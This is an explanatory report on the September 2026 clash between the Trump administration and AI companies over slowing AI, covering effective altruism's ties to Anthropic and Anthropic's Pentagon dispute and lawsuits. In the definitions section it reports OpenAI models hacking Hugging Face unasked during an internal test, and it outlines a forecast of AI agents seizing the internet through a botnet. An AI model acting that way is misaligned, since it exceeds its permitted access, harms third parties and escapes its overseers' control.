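# The Trump administration's rejection of an AI slowdown and its attacks on Anthropic and effective altruism, September 2026

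## What happened, and the terms needed to follow it

In September 2026 the Trump administration and the heads of several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies disagreed publicly over whether advanced AI is dangerous enough for government to slow or regulate it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for slower development across the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably, as Karpf noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). President Donald Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). He then dismissed the danger in posts covered by ABC News in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

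Both camps wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that Trump saw AI leadership as a contest between the two countries and wanted as little regulation as possible. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a coordinated slowdown would not necessarily lose the United States its lead. The two sides disagreed about the size of the danger, the effect of caution on that lead, and the motives behind the warnings. Trump and his allies held that the warnings were overblown or self-serving. Amodei acknowledged that his company's safety work had brought accusations of "regulatory capture", which is when a company or industry shapes rules for its own advantage. Some who favoured regulation did not trust Amodei to design it. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI riskier, but doubted that the industry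 should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

Two reports in the business magazine Fortune were published before and after the most heated part of the dispute. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026), from 15 September, describes fear of AI catastrophe reaching the general public. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) followed on 23 September. By then the administration was attacking effective altruism for spreading AI "doom". The movement uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with time and money. In the eight days between the two reports, much of the argument had moved from the danger of AI to the people warning about it. Both reports came out before the White House and the companies signed a safety accord on 29 September.

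### Timeline

- 21 July: OpenAI (2026) discloses that its models hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, during an internal test.
- 9 September: Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic and OpenAI safety researcher, warns on Fox News that self-improving AI could take over the world.
- 12 September: Amodei publishes his essay.
- 14 September: Trump calls AI risks a hoax.
- 15 September: Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that top administration voices have made effective altruism a target.
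- 24 September: Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report an effort to cast Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism".
- 29 September: Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 3 November: Americans vote in the midterm elections.
- November: Amodei publishes an outline for AI safety legislation.

### The basic terms

An existential risk is a danger that could kill all of humanity or permanently ruin its future. A large enough asteroid is the usual example. A war that killed a hundred million people would not count as an existential risk, because the survivors could rebuild. Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone by 2030 made headlines in September. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns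 day of accelerating ambition*.

Loss of control is when AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's models did something nobody had asked them to do, and news outlets wrote of AI going "rogue", as Fatimah did in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). But Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion and stopped it, so the incident met only the first part of the definition. Amodei worries that full loss of control could happen within six to twelve months, with a similar swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) taking over the entire internet through a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

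Loss of control and existential risk need separate names because either can occur without the other. A botnet on the scale of that forecast would be a disaster, but humanity would survive it. A terrorist could threaten everyone by using an obedient AI to design a plague. Amodei lists such misuse as a separate risk.

A frontier company builds the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are examples. A bank that uses Claude to answer its customers is not a frontier company, because another company built the model. There are few frontier companies, which is part of the reason a coordinated slowdown seemed possible. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the September accord. Nvidia mainly sells the chips that the others use to train their models.

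Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then do the same. For example, a model might find a cheaper way to train its successor, which, being more capable, could find a bigger saving for the next model. Each round may be faster than the last. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly for this reason, and that the process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

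People alarmed about AI argue that self-improvement makes models more capable faster than researchers can check them, that unchecked models slip out of control, and that a capable enough model out of control could kill everyone. A sceptic can reject any of these steps. For example, someone may accept that AI is speeding up its own development and that models sometimes misbehave, but still expect engineers to catch the serious failures, as Hugging Face's engineers did.

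### Four demands that press reports often merged

Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon had not explained what anyone was supposed to do. Other people's proposals differed more than the coverage suggested. Kahn described Amodei as calling for a "slowdown or pause", although Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting model training. Stanciuc's headline was about Trump rejecting a slowdown, while CBS News' headline the same day, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026), was about regulation.

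A halt would stop companies from training more capable models, either for a fixed period or until some condition was met. The best-known request for one came in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks this made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks extra time would be valuable with today's models. Even so, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in part because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

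Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which models become more capable, without stopping work on them. Companies would take the time to correct and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Amodei estimates that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. That is a judgement about how quickly safety research would advance, and nobody can test it beforehand. Altman told Fortune's editor-in-chief that OpenAI favoured an industry-wide slowdown, and hinted that talks with rivals had begun. In July, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed a statement urging the White House to slow their companies down, according to Pirate Wires (2026), an outlet hostile to effective altruism. They addressed the government because a company that slows down alone risks losing customers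 to those that do not.

Safety rules differ from a slowdown because a company could obey all of them and still move at full speed. Such rules might require it to test models for dangerous abilities, report incidents or admit auditors. Amodei prefers embedded evaluators, independent safety reviewers who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to having them without waiting for a law. Three of the five parts of his November outline are safety rules, covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The other two, speed limits on recursive self-improvement and a provision for pacing, would directly restrain development. A legislator could consistently vote for the safety rules and against the restraints.

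The distinction also helps explain Trump's actions in September. Fifteen days after calling AI risks a hoax, he signed an accord under which companies promised outside evaluation and independent board oversight. He had rejected pacing but accepted voluntary safety rules.

An international agreement would bind governments, above all China's. Coxon asked for one. In a Fox News clip that The Daily Wire reproduced, he argued that countries had "no other choice but to cooperate internationally" because an arms race would be disastrous. Amodei puts global coordination third in his plan, on the conditions that governments find ways to verify each other's compliance and that the United States keeps its export controls on China in the meantime. An agreement could contain any of the other demands, from a shared halt to a hotline for reporting accidents, so support for one reveals little until someone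 specifies its terms.

### What a president can do alone, and what needs Congress

An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies. It cannot place a new duty on a private company unless Congress has already granted the president that authority in a statute. On 29 September, for example, Trump ordered the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". The order applied to agencies, but he had to ask Congress to put the new term into law. Presidents sometimes interpret old statutes broadly to find the authority they need. In 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Without new legislation, such measures can end when the president changes, as this one did when Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

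The executive branch can also use procurement, the government's buying of goods and services, to favour suppliers that accept its terms and drop those that refuse. A harsher measure is the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation, which declares a supplier a danger to national security and limits its use in defence work. Anthropic had faced this kind of pressure before September.

Export controls are federal limits on which foreign people and countries may receive a technology. Congress wrote the underlying law but left the executive branch wide discretion over which technologies to restrict. The controls are best known for restricting sales of advanced chips to China. They can also affect American AI models, which customers abroad use over the internet, and a limit on foreign access can disrupt a model's release in the United States.

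The government can also rely on persuasion. In June, OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, though no new law compelled it to. A company that depends on federal contracts and export decisions has good reason to agree when officials ask. *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) discusses this episode alongside Anthropic's refusal to court the administration in the usual way.

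The September accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", in effect conceding that no court would enforce it. His adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility", while Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Without a statute, such a board could advise and embarrass companies but not fine them.

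Congress must pass a law to impose binding duties on every frontier company, with penalties for breaking them. Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, also requires an act of Congress, although regulations can sometimes override state law if Congress has given an agency the power to write them. A president who dislikes California's AI safety statute can send government lawyers to challenge it in court but cannot repeal it by executive order.

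Antitrust law is the least obvious obstacle to pacing, but it may be the most important. It bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, a court could treat that as a conspiracy to hold back better products, whatever their reasons. Amodei said that some forms of coordination would therefore require a government exemption. The Justice Department could promise not to prosecute, but state attorneys general and private parties can also bring antitrust cases, and only Congress can reliably prevent those.

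A president can negotiate with China without anyone's approval, and the White House took steps in September towards an incident-reporting hotline. A formal treaty would need the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Companies can admit evaluators or slow their own work whenever they like. The demands that would bind every company require legislation from Congress, which Garekar described in mid-September as divided and inactive. Trump could sign or veto any bill it passed.

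### The people

- Donald Trump, the president, rejected a slowdown and later signed the accord with the companies.
- JD Vance, the vice president, worked in venture capital before he entered the Senate.
- Pete Hegseth runs the Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War.
- Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, is the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and oversees its work on AI.
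- Susie Wiles is the White House chief of staff.
- Scott Bessent, a former hedge fund manager, is treasury secretary.
- Howard Lutnick is commerce secretary, and his department administers most export controls on technology.
- David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, was already blaming public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" in late 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported.
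- Dario Amodei, who trained as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014, co-founded Anthropic and leads it.
- Sam Altman leads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.
- Elon Musk runs SpaceX, the parent of the AI company xAI, and is on famously bad terms with Altman.
- Jensen Huang leads Nvidia and sat beside Trump at the White House meeting on the accord.

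## Effective altruism and its ties to AI companies, 2009 to 2025

Effective altruism began with charity. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they judge most effective. It started with 23 members and had more than 11,500 by 2026. Ord and MacAskill built on the philosopher Peter Singer's argument, made in the early 1970s, that someone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up money to save a child far away. As Forlini puts it, they treated charity like a maths problem and looked for the causes that did the most good per dollar.

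### Comparing two charities

Suppose a donor with $1 million is choosing between two charities. One hands out bed nets in a region with malaria. At $5 each, $1 million buys 200,000 nets, which protect 400,000 people if two sleep under each net. If malaria would otherwise kill one in 1,000 of those people while the nets last, and the nets prevent half of those deaths, the donation saves 200 lives at $5,000 each.

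The other charity pays for cancer treatment in a rich country, at $100,000 a patient, so the same $1 million treats ten people. If the treatment saves half of them, the donor has saved five lives, at $200,000 each. An effective altruist buys the nets because they save forty times as many people for the same money.

The numbers are illustrative, but $5,000 is a realistic order of magnitude. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, estimates that the $2.6 billion it has directed to charities averted 340,000 deaths. That is about $7,600 per death averted, a crude average because some of the money went to programmes with other aims.

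The comparison assumes that a life in Malawi counts as much as a life in Manchester. Most people feel that they owe more to their family and neighbours. Effective altruists usually do too, but they try not to let this feeling affect their decisions about charity. Many extend the same impartiality to animals and to people not yet born. In a 2022 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karnofsky described the movement's usual ethics as roughly the greatest good for the greatest number, where anyone who can suffer or feel pleasure counts. He had reservations about this view and thought the idea about who counts might be its weaker part.

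### The longtermist argument for AI safety

Longtermism is the view that protecting people who will live in the far future is a leading moral priority. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Future people matter as much as people alive today.
2. If humanity survives, there could be vastly more of them than there are of us.
3. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all of those later lives.
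4. Advanced AI has some chance of causing extinction.
5. Work done now can lower that chance.

So even a tiny reduction in the risk could be worth more than almost anything else a donor can buy. Suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity avoids extinction, and $1 billion of safety research cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million. A trillion divided by a million is one million, so the research saves a million lives in expectation (the average outcome, weighted by probability), at $1,000 a life. The same $1 billion spent on bed nets would save 200,000 people.

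For a donor who counts only the eight billion people alive today, cutting the risk by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, at $125,000 each, making the nets a far better use of the money. But if the research cut the risk by one in 10,000, it would save 800,000 living people in expectation, at $1,250 each, and would be more cost-effective than the nets even without counting future generations. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone within a few years can therefore reject longtermism and still put AI safety first. Coxon's warning about 2030 concerned this kind of near-term risk.

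The main objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. No experiment can show that a research grant lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, and the grant might raise the risk, for example by helping a company build dangerous systems sooner. If the grant is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero, however many people might live in the future. Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone loses anything if future people never exist.

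Karnofsky largely accepted the point about ignorance. Asked about MacAskill's book on longtermism, he said his default view of the long-run future was that "almost nothing I can do will actually make sense". The book warned both that economic growth might stop and that humanity might gain powerful technologies too quickly, and he did not know which danger should guide anyone's actions. He made an exception for AI because he thought it could transform the world soon enough for present work to have predictable effects. AI has since advanced very quickly, which supports his view that it could transform the world soon. The effects of particular grants have proved harder to predict, and his best-known grant is still in dispute.

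### Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and the growth of safety funding

Karnofsky made that grant at Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025. GiveWell had set it up with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. It gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, a reported $30 million in 2017, according to Scribner, although Karnofsky remembered the year as 2016. In return, Open Philanthropy received a seat on OpenAI's board for a few years.

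Critics objected almost immediately. Hoffman (2017) calculated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI gained more from Open Philanthropy's endorsement than from the money. That October, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups studying AI risk (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017), which was an eighth of what OpenAI had received.

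Karnofsky replied that the board seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage. He agreed that faster progress is bad in that it leaves less time to prepare, but he guessed that without OpenAI a similar company would exist and would care less about the risks. A participant in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* said it was a misunderstanding to think that OpenAI owed its existence to the grant, but conceded that it is hard to establish what difference any one director makes. That difficulty weakens the defence of the grant as much as the criticism, since the seat was much of the reason for making it.

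Karnofsky later left the board, citing a conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped launch Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined it in 2021. Two years later she and three other directors dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Many people in Silicon Valley blamed effective altruism. Commenters on an Effective Altruism Forum post titled *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* were still arguing about this in March 2025. One pointed out that the board had accused Altman of dishonesty, and that one of the necessary votes came from Adam D'Angelo, who was not, to the commenter's knowledge, an effective altruist. Another answered that, whatever the original reasons, the fight had become a referendum on effective altruism and AI safety by the time senior staff sided with Altman.

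The OpenAI grant now looks small compared with the funder's annual budget for AI safety. The figures below come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). They are commitments, which the funder may pay out over several years. The AI column covers technical safety research, security and bringing more people into the field.

| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity |
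|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | on course for more than $1 billion | more than $150 million so far |

Scribner is therefore right that the movement helped fund parts of the AI safety field. But AI has not displaced the older causes. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a gift to GiveWell about as large as its own AI safety budget for the whole year, according to the forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*.

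### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

The movement once expected a second fortune on the scale of Moskovitz's, from Sam Bankman-Fried. As a student, he heard from MacAskill about "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job to donate much of the salary. He went into finance, founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and became the best-known effective altruist. In November 2022, FTX's customers tried to withdraw their money, but billions of dollars were missing because Bankman-Fried had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use their deposits. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

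Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund collapsed with his exchange, FTX. Effective Ventures, the parent of several of the movement's main organisations, later agreed to pay the FTX estate about $27 million, the amount it had received from FTX in 2022. FTX had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic. The bankruptcy administrators sold that stake in 2024 for roughly $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying creditors.

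The fraud raised the awkward question of whether stealing from crypto traders to buy bed nets could be justified if all that matters is the total good. In the same podcast interview, shortly before FTX fell, Karnofsky had said that effective altruists had unusually high integrity, "more despite utilitarianism than because of it", and that it was unclear whether utilitarianism even forbids lying. He also named Bankman-Fried among the billionaires who wanted to do as much good as possible. Nobody can say how far the philosophy, rather than ambition or greed, explains the crime. Many effective altruists condemned it, and ordinary utilitarian reasoning also counts against it, since the fraud hurt both its victims and the causes it was supposed to fund.

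Time magazine reported in 2023 that Tara Mac Aulay, a co-founder of Alameda, and others had warned two of the movement's leaders, MacAskill and Karnofsky, in 2018 about Bankman-Fried's conduct. Karnofsky said he did not remember hearing about it from her and had found no sign of it in his email, but he did not rule it out.

After the collapse, some people avoided the effective altruist label. One commenter on the March 2025 forum post, who called himself "a proud EA", thought that this avoidance had hurt the movement, as had the scandal itself. He argued that the movement lost the public support of people who would have improved its reputation. The number of people answering the movement's survey fell by about two fifths between 2022 and 2024, but this is weak evidence that many people left, because people can skip the survey and stay in the movement.

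### Anthropic's people, investors and trustees

Anthropic has closer ties to the movement than OpenAI does. The March 2025 post lists many of them. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog. He once shared a house with Karnofsky and the safety researcher Paul Christiano, while he and Christiano were advising Open Philanthropy. Amanda Askell, an early employee who works on Claude's character, was the 67th to sign the pledge and used to be married to MacAskill. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, remembers a car journey with Amodei when both were doctoral students, during which they discussed which charities could do the most good.

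Three of the movement's largest donors, Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can choose some of the company's directors. The three trustees the post names were the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a former managing director of GiveWell, and the head of a charity that GiveWell had long supported.

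People have continued to move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him that year for the careers group 80,000 Hours, told listeners that Karnofsky's wife's position gave him a big financial stake in the company's success and made it impossible to see him as independent. In November, Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was making the same move to help design Claude's character and its constitution, the written principles that guide the model.

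Anthropic's leaders nevertheless say they are not effective altruists. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she was "not the expert on effective altruism", did not identify with the term and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Askell told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that it was "not a theme of the organization". Curi and Caputo report that Dario Amodei has also insisted in interviews that he is not a member of the movement.

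The forum post called it dishonest to suggest there were no strong ties. One commenter quoted a 2017 wedding web page that described Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky as "both excited about effective altruism". Others thought it unfair to use a wedding page against anyone. Amodei has since offered a better comparison, to people who share parts of a political ideology without belonging to the party, which fits the evidence reasonably well. Her remark to Wired that she was not an expert is much harder to believe, because she is married to a founder of two of the movement's main institutions.

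Anthropic's strong ties to effective altruism do not show that the movement controls it. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist wrote under the post that the company was "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company" but vastly less so than the movement's own organisations. The employee added that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from effective altruists. Some of them think no responsible person should be building systems like Anthropic's.

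Kevin Roose reported a version of that complaint in The New York Times in 2023, in a feature that the forum post *Linkpost NY Times feature on Anthropic* quotes at length. Sceptics asked why a company so afraid of powerful AI kept building it, and some suspected that AI labs were spreading fear to advertise their products. Dario Amodei replied that researchers need advanced models to study their dangers, and that the same discoveries often make models both riskier and easier to control. He also argued that if everyone with a conscience stayed out, only reckless people would be left to build AI. Roose found the last argument the least convincing, because it assumes that Anthropic's motives will stay pure under commercial pressure.

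Outsiders also have a financial reason for suspicion. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares. Those shares were worth $112 billion at the company's stock market debut in November 2026, Pollard reports, more than a hundred times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety that year. The headline of Canelakes (2026) describes the promise as "voluntary, revocable", and nobody knows how much of the money will go to effective altruist causes. In March 2025, a commenter warned that people who hope for grants from Anthropic's founders might go easy on the company, attack OpenAI harder, or shade their policy proposals in Anthropic's favour. Even if none of them did, a legislator could reasonably wonder whether they had. The commenter suggested a firewall between donors with a stake in Anthropic and the people who choose the grants.

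### Who effective altruists are

The figures usually cited on the movement's members come from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2024*. (Forlini credits it to the Effective Altruism Forum, the website that published the results.) About 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right, while 7.3% were libertarian. Respondents were 68.8% male and 75% white, with an average age of 32.4. A quarter were vegan. Almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25.

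Rethink Priorities recruited respondents through an open invitation, *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024), rather than drawing a random sample. Anyone who considered themselves part of the movement could respond, and 2,078 people did. One local group organiser asked when the survey would close so they could plan how to get members to fill it in. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the movement's true make-up, and they suspect that the survey misses many of its less committed members. A leftward majority of that size is unlikely to be an accident of sampling, but the percentages are not accurate to a decimal place. The survey also does not measure the politics of Anthropic's staff or of AI safety researchers generally, many of whom have nothing to do with the movement.

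Members also disagree about priorities. According to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, global health and poverty dominated the early surveys. In 2024, at least half of respondents still thought each major cause on the list deserved significant resources, including climate change and mental health, which ranked near the bottom.

### Policy fellows in Washington

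The movement's influence on government became controversial before Trump returned to office. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit with funding from Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the network was steering lawmakers' attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, such as racial bias. They also feared that licensing rules for powerful models would protect the leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had ties to Open Philanthropy.

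The fellowships can be defended on the grounds that Congress has few technical experts of its own and has long accepted them from outside. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a similar programme since 1973. Fellows work for the office that hosts them, and its elected member can ignore their advice, which answers the charge that donors were writing the laws. It is a weaker answer to the concern that donors influence which issues get legislators' attention, because a donor who pays for experts on one kind of risk makes busy legislators more likely to hear about that risk.

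Politico followed this in December 2023 with a report on the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND staff had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting requirement. The report gave Republicans who disliked the order a donor network to blame for it. RAND confirmed its part in the work and defended its research as independent.

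## The administration's AI policy and its conflict with Anthropic, January 2025 to early September 2026

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. The order had imposed only two main kinds of rule, on AI developers and on cloud companies, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Three days later, Trump signed a replacement that made American dominance in AI the goal. In July, the administration released an action plan called "Winning the Race", and Trump signed an order against "woke" AI in government.

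### The order against state AI laws

That left the states as the main source of new rules. Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and Amodei argued publicly against it. In July 2025 the Senate struck the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

Trump then tried to get part of the same result without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order meant to help the United States win the AI race by "preempting or penalizing" burdensome state rules, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) put it. He complained, among other things, that companies faced a patchwork of state laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and told agencies to look for federal grants they could withhold from states whose laws the administration disliked. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to list the "onerous" state laws. Jenner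 & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* predicted that Colorado and California would be the most likely targets.

The order had obvious legal weaknesses. The task force would have to persuade judges that a state law conflicted with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and agencies can attach new conditions to grants only where Congress has let them. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, had analysed a leaked draft in November and found the signed version nearly identical in substance. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought states were certain to challenge any concrete step the administration took.

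### Sacks's charges against Anthropic

Anthropic had backed a state law of the kind Trump wanted to stop, California's SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In October 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, published an essay describing his fear of the systems he was helping to build. Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

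Amodei replied within a week. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on most AI policy, had praised the action plan and was working with the Pentagon. He preferred a single federal standard to fifty state ones, but did not want to block the states while Congress did nothing. On startups, he pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

The exemption in SB 53 answers the complaint about startups well, at least for that law, which binds Anthropic and its biggest rivals alike. The exemption does not settle the broader suspicion, because a company can sincerely fear a technology and also benefit from rules that it finds easier to follow than its competitors do. The following June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic had asked only for transparency in earlier years because the dangers were still too vague for anyone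 to write good rules against them.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

The next dispute, after the policy quarrel with Sacks, was about a contract. Much of the detail comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

Intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. National security users had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the public version. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic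 could not see the military's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing them.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the talks. He did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous killing, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, he thought a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do. Officials may be able to lawfully obtain records of a person's purchases, movements and public posts, and an AI system could combine those records for everyone, which no agency ever had enough analysts to do.

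The Pentagon's main argument was that Congress and the courts determine what the military may lawfully do, and that elected leaders and their appointees choose among the lawful options. On this view, a supplier that forbids some of those options makes a decision nobody elected it to make. Hegseth told Amodei in February that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

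Michael also worried that a commander facing a swarm of drones could hardly wait for Anthropic to approve an exception to one of the prohibitions. He said the company's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call in real time to get one. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the operation as the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to how it had used Claude.

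These are good reasons for the Pentagon to switch to another AI supplier, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do. Hegseth next threatened to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, a step these reasons support less well.

### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to work without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is too important to do without.

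Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump called the company a "Radical Left AI company" on Truth Social and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and mocked its "defective altruism". The administration was already attacking Anthropic over effective altruism almost seven months before the September campaign.

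Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. For example, an airline that flew troops would have had to stop using Claude to answer passengers' emails. This threatened Anthropic far more than losing its Pentagon agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year. The company told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

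The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began removing Claude within days. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater".

### Two designations and two court cases

On 3 March Hegseth formalized the designation under two statutes, which led to two lawsuits, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. One statute, Section 3252 of the military procurement code, dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks through foreign-made technology. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly, and challenges under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

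| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: exclusion lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| What followed | Further appeals likely; the government had already appealed against the March injunction | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

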